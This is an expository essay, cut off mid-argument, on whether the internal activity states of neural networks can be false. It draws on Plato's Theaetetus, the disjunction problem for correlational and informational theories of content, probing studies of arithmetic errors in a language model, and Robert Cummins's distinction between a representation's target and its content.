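# Can a neural network's inner states be false? Representation, error and truth in belief-like states

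## Plato's archer and the question it raises about neural networks

In philosophy, a mental representation is a state of a thinker that is about something else. A pattern of activity in someone's brain can stand for a dog in the garden, and if the animal is really a fox, the pattern is wrong about it. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image recognisers and chatbots, also have inner patterns of activity, which consist of numbers rather than nerve impulses. Engineers routinely call these patterns representations, but people disagree about whether the word means as much there as it does for brains. Some hold that a pattern inside a trained network can itself be wrong about the world. Others hold that it is a physical state like any other, and that calling it right or wrong only reflects how people use it.

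The problem of how anything in a thinker can be false is much older than computers. Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus* (c. 369 BC; trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921) discusses it at length and compares a false judgment to a bad archer's shot.

### The wax, the archer and the sum of five and seven

In a dialogue by Plato, Socrates and a young mathematician, Theaetetus, are looking for a definition of knowledge. Theaetetus suggests true opinion. Socrates replies that false opinion has long puzzled him, and he gives two arguments that it cannot exist. In the first, a man judges that Theaetetus is Socrates. If he knows them both, he will not confuse them. If he knows neither, he cannot have either in mind. If he knows only one, he will hardly mistake the one he knows for the one he does not. The second argument compares opinion to perception. Whoever sees, hears or touches must perceive something that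 is there, so whoever has an opinion ought to have it about something that is. A person who judged what is not would be judging nothing, and so would not be judging at all.

In a discussion of Plato's explanation of false belief, Berman (1996) says that false belief looks impossible if we assume that a belief can exist only when there is something for it to be about. He also remarks that the difficulty is in explaining falsity, not truth.

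Socrates then proposes a model in which everyone has a block of wax in the soul. Perceptions and thoughts leave imprints on it, as signet rings do, and a person knows a thing for as long as its imprint lasts. If Socrates has good imprints of both Theaetetus and his teacher Theodorus but sees the two men indistinctly from far off, he can hurry to match each sight to its imprint and swap them, as people put a shoe on the wrong foot. Plato writes of a man who fails to match each imprint to its own perception that "like a bad archer he shoots beside the mark and misses it."

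The wax model answers the argument from knowing. The man knows both people and still errs, because the error lies in how he matches a perception to a memory, not in either one alone. The model also explains why some people err more than others. Imprints blur in soft wax, are too shallow in hard wax, and crowd together in a small soul, so the person matches things to them slowly and often wrongly.

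Plato's Socrates refutes the wax model with an example from arithmetic. A man asks himself what five and seven make, with no objects in front of him to count, and answers eleven. Theaetetus agrees that many people make this kind of mistake, and that it is more likely with larger numbers. On the wax model, the man must have mistaken his imprint of twelve for his imprint of eleven. But the model explains error as matching a perception to the wrong imprint, and it has already ruled out confusing two imprints when no perception is involved. Socrates concludes that either there is no false opinion or a man can fail to know what he knows.

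A second model is meant to allow for that last possibility. The soul is an aviary and pieces of knowledge are the birds in it. A man possesses every bird but has in hand only the one he has caught, and he errs when he reaches for a pigeon and catches a ringdove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* shows why this fails, using the case of a man who adds five and seven and catches eleven. If he was after twelve, he has taken eleven for twelve, which is the confusion the model was meant to explain. If he was after eleven, he must already have believed that five and seven make eleven. The natural answer is that he was after *whichever number is the sum of five and seven*, but that requires him to think of twelve under a description without recognising it as twelve. The model doesn't allow this, because birds, like imprints, are inert tokens that come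 without descriptions, and a person either has hold of one or does not.

Scholars disagree about whether false belief puzzled Plato himself. The encyclopedia holds that it did not, and that he was exposing the assumptions behind Theaetetus's puzzlement. *False Judgment in Plato's Theaetetus*, a dissertation, argues that the problem did trouble him and that he wanted to refute Protagoras, who had suggested that false beliefs are impossible. Both readings agree on the point that matters for neural networks, that the dialogue's models of false belief fail because of their assumptions about how a mind relates to the objects of its judgments.

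### What an arrow lacks

For the image of the archer to apply to a machine, each of its parts needs a counterpart. The arrow is the thing that can go wide. The target is what it should have hit, and the aim is what makes the disc the target rather than the tree behind it; an arrow shot at random misses nothing. The miss has a size, such as an inch or ten yards. Somebody must be able to see the miss, but that need not be the archer. Late in the aviary discussion, Theaetetus proposes that pieces of ignorance fly among the pieces of knowledge. Plato has Socrates object that a man who caught one would take it for knowledge, and so would hold a false opinion without thinking it false.

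The obvious candidate for the arrow in a neural network is some inner pattern of activity. It is much less clear what the pattern's target would be, or what could aim it at that target without an archer.

The image also has a deeper problem. An arrow that misses its target is not false, because it makes no claim about the target. Many things can fail without being false, such as a pump that stops pumping. So something more is needed for a miss to count as a falsehood.

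Plato already had the missing idea a few pages before the archer appears, where he has Socrates define opinion as a silent conversation of the soul with itself, in which it affirms and denies until it settles. In the *Sophist*, a later dialogue, Plato (1921) applies the idea to the sentence "Theaetetus flies". The sentence is about Theaetetus, who exists and is sitting there. It attributes flying to him, and flying is different from everything that is true of him. The argument that a false judgment would be about nothing therefore fails, because what the sentence is about is separate from what it attributes to that thing, and only the attribution is wrong.

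Having a meaning is also not enough to make something true or false. Aristotle points out in *On Interpretation* that the word "goat-stag" signifies something but is neither true nor false until someone adds "is" or "is not". Even a whole sentence, such as a prayer, can have a meaning without being true or false. A falsehood therefore requires something that the item is about, something that the item attributes to it, and a commitment to that attribution being true.

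### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. An input, such as an image or a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers *x*. The simplest kind of layer multiplies these by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function. This is written *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* hold the adjustable numbers and *f* might just replace negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes *h* as its input, and so on until the last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible label for an image or a probability for each possible next word in a text.

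The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The network processes an example, and an error measure *L* gives how far its output is from the wanted one. The training program calculates how *L* would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger, then shifts *w* a small step in the direction that lowers *L*. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. The wanted output for an image recogniser is often a label supplied by a person, while for a language model it is at first the next word of an existing text, whether or not that text is true.

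After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the lists *h* change with every input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences talk about representation, calls such a list an internal state because the phrase leaves open whether the state represents anything. Nobody designs these states by hand. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the standard example of an image recogniser whose early layers come to work as edge detectors while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects. In ordinary training, the error measure applies only to the output. A miss like the archer's is therefore easy to find in the output, but training sets no target for the states in the middle of the calculation.

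In machine learning, "representation" often just means an internal state of this kind, but philosophers require more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. It distinguishes a representation's vehicle from its content, which researchers who study the insides of networks tend to conflate under the word "feature". The vehicle is the physical or numerical item that does the representing, such as one unit in a layer or a direction in the space of all possible lists *h*. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

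Like the arrow, a vehicle by itself is neither true nor false. It has a length and a direction, and it affects later layers, but only content gives it correctness conditions, meaning how the world has to be for the representation to be correct. A state with the content *there is a dog in this picture* is correct if there is a dog in the picture, and otherwise it misrepresents the picture.

When researchers report a direction for *dog*, they have found at best the counterpart of a noun, which, like Aristotle's "goat-stag", is neither true nor false on its own. For an error to be possible, activity along that direction on a given occasion has to mean something like *this is a dog*, where "this" is the current image, just as Theaetetus is the subject of "Theaetetus flies". That seems a natural reading of many cases, but it is a further claim. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*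 (2025) gives a clear example, in which part of a network represents two input shapes as being the same when they are different, and this may help to explain why the network outputs the wrong label. A representation can also be slightly or badly inaccurate, as a map can, rather than simply false like "Theaetetus flies".

### Four candidates for falsehood

People who call a neural network wrong may mean different things. The most familiar case is a false output sentence. If a chatbot produces "Canberra is in New Zealand", the sentence is false, and it would be just as false if a machine had produced it by stringing letters together at random. Its falsehood depends only on what the words mean in English and where Canberra is, so we can infer very little from it about the system that produced it.

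A second candidate is information in the weights. The weights are something like the wax in Plato's model, where an imprint is not false by itself but contributes to a falsehood when the mind applies it to something present. Training may seem to have stored a false belief in a language model that gives the same wrong birth date for a poet however the question is phrased. This misinformation likewise shows up as a tendency to produce certain internal states and outputs in response to certain inputs, so anyone looking for it has to examine the states as well as the weights.

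One might also judge the network as a whole, as one judges a scientific theory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares the two because both are concise products of data that predict new cases. It borrows an argument from the philosophy of science that such success would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded, at least roughly, to things in the world. This is some reason to expect that networks contain states that relate to the world. But the argument applies to the network as a whole, so it does not identify any particular state as wrong about a particular thing. Nor does labelling 95 percent of images correctly make an image recogniser true or false.

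The remaining candidate, and the one at issue here, is the momentary internal state, the pattern of activity that arises while the network processes a particular input. It is the closest thing in a network to the act of fitting a perception to an imprint. It occurs on a particular occasion, so there can be a fact about that occasion that it misrepresents. It also helps produce the output, so a false state could explain a false sentence rather than just redescribe it. Such a state would be belief-like if it also played enough of the roles that beliefs play in people, but it can misrepresent without being belief-like.

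A false output does not prove that the network's inner state is false. A user may have asked for a lie or a piece of fiction, or the text so far may make a false continuation the most likely one, and in those cases a well-trained network ought to produce the false sentence. A correct output can also come from false states, since two internal errors can cancel out.

An experiment on addition, Plato's own example, provides evidence of a gap between a model's internal state and its output. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, 800 three-digit additions chosen so that it got about half of them wrong. They recorded its internal state at the equals sign, just before the answer, and used these states to train probes, small models that predict some fact from a network's internal states. In the deeper layers,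 several kinds of probe recovered the first digit of the *correct* sum more than 90 percent of the time. A probe that only copied the model's answer would have been right about half the time.

The probes might have been reading the two numbers and doing the addition themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues tested an early layer, where probes could recover the digits of both numbers with accuracies between 88 and 100 percent. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to produce the answer there too, but it became readable only much deeper in the network. This doesn't fully rule out the possibility, since deeper layers might hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude that the states probably contain partial and noisy information about the right answer, which the model fails to fully use.

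This looks rather like the man with the aviary, who has twelve but comes out holding eleven. But it may be wrong to call the state true and only the output false. Probes on the same layers could also predict the first digit of the answer the model was about to give, with about 92 percent accuracy across right and wrong answers. Since about half the answers were wrong, the probes must have recovered most of the wrong digits too. If a state's content included everything a probe can read from it, a single state would represent the sum both correctly and incorrectly.

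## Why correlation alone leaves no room for error

A state can be wrong only if it has one content rather than another. Probes can decode conflicting answers from the same state, as in the addition experiment, so something other than correlation must determine its content.

One simple suggestion is that a state means whatever it reliably correlates with. In this sense, smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. The rings mean this even if nobody interprets them, so the idea appeals to people who want to explain how a purely physical thing can mean something.

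Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a case of measles. If Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, then she has measles. If it turns out that she has an allergy instead, the spots never meant measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles", on the other hand, keeps its meaning even when she is well. A theory that starts from natural meaning therefore has to explain how falsehood is possible.

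### Meaning as information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed the idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). As Artiga and Sebastián summarise his definition in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state *R* carries information about a state of affairs *S* if, given certain background conditions, *P*(*S* | *R*) = 1 while *P*(*S*) < 1. This means that *S* is certain once *R* occurs, and was not certain already. On the simplest version of the theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about.

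No state can misrepresent if representation requires a probability of 1. If *R* ever occurs without a horse, the probability that a horse is present given *R* is below 1, so *R* never represented that a horse was present. Artiga and Sebastián add that natural states are hardly ever connected with certainty, so very little would represent anything.

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, showed that it is not enough to relax the requirement of certainty and say that a state represents whatever *reliably* causes it. *Covariance II*, a chapter on his work, reports that he called this view the crude causal theory.

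### A cow at night

Suppose horses reliably cause a state, H, in someone's head. The person then sees a cow in the dark, and H occurs. We want to say that the person has mistaken the cow for a horse.

When a cow outside the window at night causes H, that is a mistake only if H means *horse*. According to the crude causal theory, H means *horse* because horses reliably cause it. But cows at night reliably cause it too, so by the theory's own standard H means *horse or cow at night*. The animal outside the window is a cow at night, so H is true.

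The theory treats any other mistake the same way. If donkeys in fog also cause H, the theory adds them to what H means. Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984, a disjunction being a claim whose parts are joined by "or". Disjunctive contents are fine in themselves, and some creature might well have a use for this one, but the theory gives no principled reason ever to prefer *horse* to the longer content, under which there is no error.

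### Counting the bits

Later theories compare correlations instead of requiring certainty. *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) proposes that a neural state refers to the set of causes on which it depends most strongly, taking all viewing conditions together. A standard measure of such dependence is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits; one bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

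Suppose we apply this measure without restricting the candidates. A network processes 1,000 images, and we watch one of its units.

| Images | Number | The unit |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 500 | fires |
| Cows by day | 450 | stays silent |
| Cows at night | 50 | fires |

If the answer to a question is "yes" with probability *p*, our uncertainty about it is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

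Half the images show horses, so before looking at the unit, our uncertainty about whether an image shows a horse is *H*(0.5) = 1 bit. If the unit is silent, the image certainly doesn't show a horse, so the uncertainty is 0. If it fires, which it does for 550 images, the probability of a horse is 500/550, or about 0.91, and the uncertainty is *H*(0.91), or about 0.44 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44 + 0.45 × 0, or about 0.24 bits, so the unit carries about 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 bits of information about whether the image shows a horse.

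The answer to "Is it a horse or a cow at night?" is yes for 550 images, so our initial uncertainty is *H*(0.55), about 0.99 bits. Once we know whether the unit fires, we know the answer for certain, so the unit carries all 0.99 bits.

If a state represents what it carries most information about, this unit represents "horse or cow at night" and is right about all 1,000 images. Dretske's stricter definition gives the same result, because when the unit fires, "horse" is only 91 percent probable but "horse or cow at night" is certain.

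The outcome is the same whatever the numbers are. Let *U* be whether the unit fires and *C* be any candidate content. The information that one carries about the other is *H*(*U*) − *H*(*U* | *C*), where the last term is the uncertainty about the unit that remains once we know whether *C* holds. This information can never exceed *H*(*U*), and it reaches that maximum when *C* determines whether the unit fires. In an ordinary image recogniser with fixed weights, the input determines this, so we can let *C* be "the input is one of those that make the unit fire". No other candidate can carry more information than this *C*, and the unit is never wrong about it.

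Defenders of the approach reply by restricting the candidates. Eliasmith excludes any that mention a viewing condition. He argues that content depends on how a state behaves across all conditions, and that it makes no sense to ask how a state depends on cows-at-night across all conditions when most of them are not night. This leaves horses and cows as candidates. The unit fires for every horse and for one cow in ten, so it represents horses and misrepresents fifty cows as horses.

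This does produce an error, but it requires a way to tell a viewing condition from a feature of the thing seen. Eliasmith concedes that the two can be hard to separate and suggests leaving the matter to sciences such as psychophysics. Separating them may be even harder for an image recogniser, which receives both a dark night and a black coat as low pixel values. The restriction also does not help with lookalikes that fool the system in any light. Eliasmith accepts that if he could never tell dogs from cats, his state would be about both, and calling a cat a dog would be an error only by other people's standards.

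Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) compares single classes of things instead of averages, and takes a concept to represent the class most likely to have caused it. The result again depends on which classes are candidates. The unit fires with probability 1 for a horse and 0.1 for a cow, so it represents horses rather than cows. But if we count cows at night as a separate class, they also make it fire with probability 1.

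Artiga and Sebastián raise a different objection, using the example of a predator that avoids both honeybees and droneflies, which are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose each kind of insect triggers the predator's warning state 60 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the insects are droneflies. Then droneflies cause most of the warnings. The predator's behaviour makes sense only if the state means something like *bee*, yet the state tracks droneflies just as well. Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal's state means. The same problem arises with the 1,000 images. If we swap the numbers of horses and night cows without changing the network, the unit's information about "horse" drops from 0.76 to 0.04 bits, and its information about "cow at night" rises from 0.04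 to 0.76.

Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that a belief can be false if it only has to be *positively* correlated with its content. In the example, firing raises the probability of a horse from 0.5 to 0.91, so the unit could mean *horse* and be wrong about the night cows. But firing also raises the probability of "horse or cow at night", so this weaker condition permits error but doesn't determine which content the unit has. To compare such hypotheses, Sober and colleagues suggest a statistical criterion that weighs how well a model fits against how many adjustable parameters it has. That could favour a simpler content where the longer one adds little, but here the longer one accounts for fifty firings that "horse" leaves unexplained.

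### The missing five percent

If we use the unit as a horse detector, it classifies about 950 of 1,000 images correctly. Researchers often find probes with scores like this. But a score of 95 percent is not enough to determine whether the network is using the unit to represent horses and is sometimes wrong, or is using it to represent something else and the researchers have mislabeled it.

Some of the errors may come from the probe. The usual kind of probe computes only a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, and the layer might separate horses from night cows in a way that no weighted sum can capture. A more flexible probe might then get every image right, but a flexible enough probe can do the recognising itself. Baker and colleagues note that, given a sufficiently complicated decoder, one could say that the retina represents which object a person is looking at. Other errors may come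 from mistakes in the labels.

Suppose we have ruled all this out, and the fifty mistakes are exactly the night cows. The mistakes are clearly not random, but two explanations fit them equally well. The network may be wrong because it represents these cows as horses, or it may be right because the state represents "horse or cow at night" and the researcher has misnamed it. The researcher could raise the score to 100 percent by relabelling the fifty images, without changing the probe or the network. More data of the same kind would not help, because the state occurs in the same cases under both explanations, which differ only in when the state is correct. Probes for truth in language models have the same problem.

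*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the web forum LessWrong, describes a practical consequence of this problem. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look for a direction that is active if and only if horses are present. A network that sometimes mistakes cows for horses may have no such direction, even if one of its directions does represent horses. That direction would seem to have several unrelated meanings, and a researcher might discard it for that reason.

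Comparing whole networks has the same problem. Landau and Keren examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained in different ways converge on a shared picture of reality. The evidence is that as models get bigger and better, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar to each other. But two networks that both mistook cows at night for horses could match perfectly on this measure. Landau and Keren conclude that such methods cannot distinguish a correct representation from an error or an accidental correlation. They also report a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the matches disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more common as models grow.

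### Prism glasses and three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues sort scientists' uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a hidden layer represents the network's input and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Level 2 also requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format that the rest of the system could use. Checking whether a simple probe can read a fact from a state is a typical Level 2 test. At Level 3, the system must use the state, so that changing the state would change the system's behavior.

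They argue that Level 1 has no principle for identifying misrepresentation. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who at first reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. But every position still produces a distinct state, so the states carry as much information about position as they would without the glasses.

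If the horse unit fell silent for horses and night cows and fired for all the other images, every figure calculated above would stay the same. This is because mutual information measures how well we could work out the image from the state, given a table matching states to images, and not whether the state is the right one for the image.

At Level 2, error becomes possible only because the researcher adds an assumption about which task is relevant. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain region responded identically to faces and outlets. At Level 1, it would represent "face or outlet" and never be wrong. If we assume that the relevant task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about which task to assume.

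At Level 3, the researcher starts from a mistake, such as a hand grasping at empty air, and looks for the state that had the effects it would have had if an object were there. The prism wearer may count as misusing good information rather than lacking it. Either description depends on how the system uses the state, which a correlation between the state and the world doesn't show.

### Learning periods, laws and failed predictions

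One attempt to repair the information account holds that content is fixed only by correlations under normal conditions, such as good light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor raises two objections. The first is that the state might then mean only *horse in good light*. The second is that even if it does mean *horse* in good light, we still need a reason why it should mean the same in the dark.

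Dretske's own solution was that a state gets its meaning during a learning period. While someone is learning to recognise horses, a teacher corrects them until H occurs only when there is a horse. This training fixes what H means, so if a cow causes H later, H is false.

The idea of a learning period that ends suits neural networks better than animals in one respect. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, objects that animals go on learning throughout their lives, so their learning period never ends. A network's training usually does end, and its weights then stay fixed. But Buckner also objects that learners make mistakes during training and often settle for a correlation that is good enough, and this applies to networks too.

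Even a perfect correlation would not be enough. Suppose the training images included no cows at night, and the unit fired for all 500 horses and none of the 450 cows. Its firing would then correlate perfectly with both "horse" and "horse or cow at night", carrying just under one bit of information about each. We could add night cows to the training images and label them as cows. But a perfect correlation with "horse" would then require the unit to stop firing for them, which would leave no error to explain. Artiga and Sebastián likewise note that the original difficulties seem to reappear within the learning period. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a critique of Dretske and Fodor, also concludes that appealing to learning does not make misrepresentation possible.

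Dretske later accepted weaker correlations, but Buckner argues that this brings back the problem of too many contents. A state that guides a bird's feeding may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark moving specks, all of which correlate with getting a meal. Dretske's later answer relied on the function a state acquires through learning, which goes beyond correlation.

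Fodor's solution, asymmetric dependence, does without a learning history. His thought is that cows at night cause H only because horses do, and not the other way round. *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), a set of notes on the theory, states the idea as a pair of conditionals about mice and shrews. With horses and cows, they become:

- If horses did not cause H, cows at night would not cause H.
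- If cows at night did not cause H, horses would not cause H.

For H to mean *horse*, the first must be true and the second false. This seems right for a person. The cow causes H because it looks like a horse in the dark, and someone with better night vision would not make this mistake but would still recognise horses.

The usual objection is that the argument is circular. Whether the first conditional is true depends on *how* horses stop causing H. If the person no longer connects a horse's shape with H, cows at night will stop causing it too. But if all horses grew bright stripes and humps, they might no longer cause H, while a dark cow still would. We tend to ignore the second possibility because we already think of the cow as mistaken *for* a horse, which presupposes that H means *horse*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recurring danger that causal theories will assume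 the notion they are meant to explain.

An engineer could probably retrain the network so that the unit ignores night cows but still responds to horses, or the reverse. Which response depends on the other would vary with the retraining, and Fodor's conditionals do not specify which retraining to consider.

Correlation also cannot settle which of two things a state represents if the two are always found together. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, mentions the old example of cows and undetached cow parts. This matters less for the question of error, because a state that meant *undetached horse parts* would be wrong about the same pictures as one that meant *horse*.

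In a reply to the LessWrong dialogue, a reader suggests a more promising repair: a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the neuron may represent "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, the observer was wrong. Predictions can distinguish the two contents when correlation cannot, because the contents lead to different expectations even though they fit the same firings.

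Using failed predictions to explain error moves the question to the predictions, whose own contents need explaining. If an expectation of brown fur is another internal state, we can ask why it means *brown fur* and not *brown fur or patches in the dark*. A failed prediction also doesn't show which state was wrong, since someone may correctly recognise a horse but wrongly expect it to eat a carrot.

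Buckner has a similar theory, in which a representation's content is whatever the system would come to track better over time as it corrects its failed predictions. If the flashlight reveals a cow and the system learns from this to respond only to horses, then *horse* was the content all along. Buckner intends the theory for whole animals that learn flexibly, and it is hard to apply to a network whose weights no longer change. Training at least compares a language model's prediction with the actual next word. An image recogniser in use gets no feedback on whether its labels are correct.

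## Error as a mismatch between target and content

Theories on which a state means whatever it correlates with explain meaning first and then have to accommodate error. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, the American philosopher Robert Cummins (1996) says he is tired of the disjunction problem and starts instead with an account of error that any theory of meaning would then have to fit. His account is probably the most exact modern version of Plato's archer, because it explains what could count as a target inside a machine.

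### The chess machine

Cummins imagines a chess program that stores positions in a grid, POS(*row*, *column*), where each entry gives the piece on that square. The program is playing white in an endgame. In the current position, P1, the black king is at POS(1,7) and the white king is at POS(3,7). White also has a bishop and a knight.

Before choosing a move, the program works out the position that the move would lead to. It evaluates a short sequence of moves, M, in which the black king steps into the corner, the white king moves, and the black king steps out again. To do this, it needs a grid for the resulting position, P2, with the black king at POS(2,8) and the white king at POS(4,6). But the grid it builds shows a different position, P3. P3 is a stalemate, which counts as a draw, so the program rejects a good move.

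The grid shows P3 accurately, and it would be what the program needed if the moves had led to P3. Cummins therefore distinguishes the *target*, which is what the program is supposed to represent on this occasion (P2), from the *content*, which is what the grid actually represents (P3). A representation *r* that the system produces is in error on a given occasion when the target *t* on that occasion does not satisfy *c*(*r*), the content of *r*.

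The same distinction applies to perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses it to describe someone who mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat. The newspaper is the target, and the content is *cat*.

To explain what makes P2 the target, Cummins introduces the *intender*, a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. The rest of the program uses whatever grid is stored there as the current position, and the mechanism that fills the variable is an intender. The intender determines the target only under a general description, "the current position", and the state of the board determines which position that is.

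Plato's aviary had nothing that could target a number under a description such as "the sum of five and seven". An intender with that function would have twelve as its target, even if it only ever produced eleven.

Whatever determines the target must be independent of whatever determines the content, because otherwise the two could never differ. If the content determined the target, the program would make P3 its target just by building a grid for P3. If the target determined the content, the grid would mean P2 whatever pieces it showed. The crude causal theory makes this second mistake because it includes H's target, the cow at night, in what H means.

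So no representation is wrong in itself. In Cummins's example, a dog named Rover has learned to expect food when a bell rings, and the bell produces a *food* state in him. That state is an error if the mechanism that produced it has the function of representing the current sound, but not if its function is to represent what is about to happen.

### Why error is not falsehood

A grid of chess pieces, like Aristotle's "goat-stag", is neither true nor false. But when the program stores the grid as the position after M, it produces what Cummins calls an *application* of the grid to a target. This application has the false content *the position after M is P3*. Like "Theaetetus flies", it combines a subject, supplied here by the intender, with something attributed to that subject, supplied by the grid.

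The program doesn't need another state, such as an internal sentence, to represent the whole claim. If Cummins is right, even a noun-like state in a neural network, such as activity along a direction for *dog*, could contribute to a claim. The subject, "this image", might come from where the state occurs in the network and how later layers use it. Someone searching for sentence-like states would then miss the claim.

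Cummins also argues that a true representation can be an error. He describes a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same holds for a wider class of strings that includes pronounceable non-words. When asked in an exam which statement best describes the effect, the student remembers only the narrower one and gives that as the answer. The answer is true, but it is an error because the broader statement describes the effect better.

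A language model that continues a story may have to track what a deceived character believes. If some part of the model has that function, its target is the character's false belief, and a state that represented the facts instead would be an error.

### Kinds and sizes of error

In *More about Error*, a chapter of the same book, Cummins distinguishes errors a system could have avoided from errors it could not. An invented network that controls a greenhouse heater can illustrate this and his other distinctions. One of its units has the function of representing the outside temperature in degrees Celsius, so a value of 8 represents 8 °C. Like many units, this unit replaces negative numbers with zero. The heater should come on below 3 °C.

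| Outside | Unit's value | Size of error | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 0 | 10 degrees | on, as it should be |
| 15 °C | 21 | 6 degrees | off, as it should be |
| 2 °C | 4 | 2 degrees | off, and the plants freeze |

On the coldest day, the error is *forced*. A system makes a forced error when no element of its representational scheme represents the target, so whatever it produces will be wrong. The unit has no value for −10 °C, and the closest it can take is 0. The other two errors are *unforced*, because the unit could have taken the correct values, 15 and 2, but did not. Cummins's example of an unforced error is a zoologist who knows all about voles but still mistakes one for a mouse.

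Better input or more training might remove the unforced errors, but the network would need a different scheme to avoid the forced error, such as one in which the value is the temperature plus 50.

A system can also have an adequate scheme that it cannot use. *More about Error* mentions work by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who found a way for patterns of activity in a network to represent the branching structure of a sentence. For some years afterwards, researchers did not know how far networks could use this method. Gemma's unused information about the correct sums may be a similar case.

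The table also shows why Cummins wants a notion of accuracy as well as truth. On the 2 °C day, "it is 4 °C" and "it is 20 °C" are equally false, but 4 represents the temperature more accurately than 20. For Cummins, accuracy is a relation between a representation and its target, and unlike truth, it comes in degrees.

For most internal states of networks, accuracy seems a more natural measure than truth. Logic has a standard method for working out when a complex expression is true from the meanings of its parts. Cummins (2002) points out in *Truth and Meaning* that this method suits only language-like schemes. Nobody would try to apply it to pictures, maps, graphs or the lists of numbers in a network.

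The size of an error is a poor indicator of how serious it is. In the table, the largest error does no harm and the smallest one kills the plants. Size depends only on the representation and its target, while seriousness depends on what the system then does with the representation.

Cummins illustrates this with a field mouse. Mistaking a hawk for a crow is worse for the mouse than mistaking a crow for a hawk. Since the mouse has to react quickly and crows are much more common than hawks, it may do best with a fast system that never misses a hawk but often mistakes crows for hawks. Suppose that 95 of every 100 passing birds are crows, and that the mouse runs from all 5 hawks and 30 of the crows. It has identified 70 birds correctly. A mouse that took every bird for a crow would identify 95 correctly, but a hawk would soon kill it.

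Cummins denies that the mouse's *hawk* state is correct whenever it is useful. If usefulness made it correct, we could no longer say that accuracy sometimes takes more resources than it is worth. He adds that even for this mouse, *hawk* is not the better representation of any particular crow, because running away wastes time and energy. The mouse benefits from having a fast system, even though it produces false alarms.

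### Do learned vectors have a content of their own?

The greenhouse example relies on the assumption that a value of 8 means 8 °C. Someone could object that 0 means "0 °C or colder", since the rest of the network treats all those temperatures alike. The unit would then be right on the coldest day, just as the horse unit is right about everything if it means "horse or cow at night".

Cummins considers the same reinterpretation for chess. A program that plays chess badly might be playing another game, "schess", perfectly. He also imagines a device that adds 19, 18 and 25. The units column comes to 22, so the device should write 2 and carry 2, but it carries 1 and gets 52 instead of 62. We could call it an adder that misrepresented a carry, or a faultless "shmadder". Cummins concedes that the two descriptions work about equally well if we only want to describe what the device does.

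Cummins thinks the notion of error is useful for explaining why a system fails. If Sherlock Holmes has false information, he will accuse the wrong person even though he reasons perfectly. A detective with the right facts could make the same accusation by reasoning badly. We can tell these cases apart only if a representation's meaning is separate from how the system uses it. Cummins argues that theories that define content by use lose this distinction, because on those theories any evidence that a system has misused a representation is better evidence that the representation means something else.

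Cummins therefore wants content to be entirely independent of use. This is plausible for a paper map, which we can put in a drawer without changing what it shows, but much less plausible for the numbers inside a trained network.

Suppose we double the weights and the bias that feed the temperature unit, and halve the weights that carry its value to the next layer. If *z* is the sum that the unit receives and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero, then *f*(2*z*) = 2*f*(*z*), so the unit's value doubles. The halved weights cancel the doubling, and the heater behaves exactly as before. But at 4 °C the unit's value is now 8 instead of 4. Swapping the unit with its neighbour, along with all their connections, would also leave the output unchanged. The number 8 in the fifth position of a list therefore has content, if at all, only relative to the weights that produce it and the weights the next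 layer applies to it.

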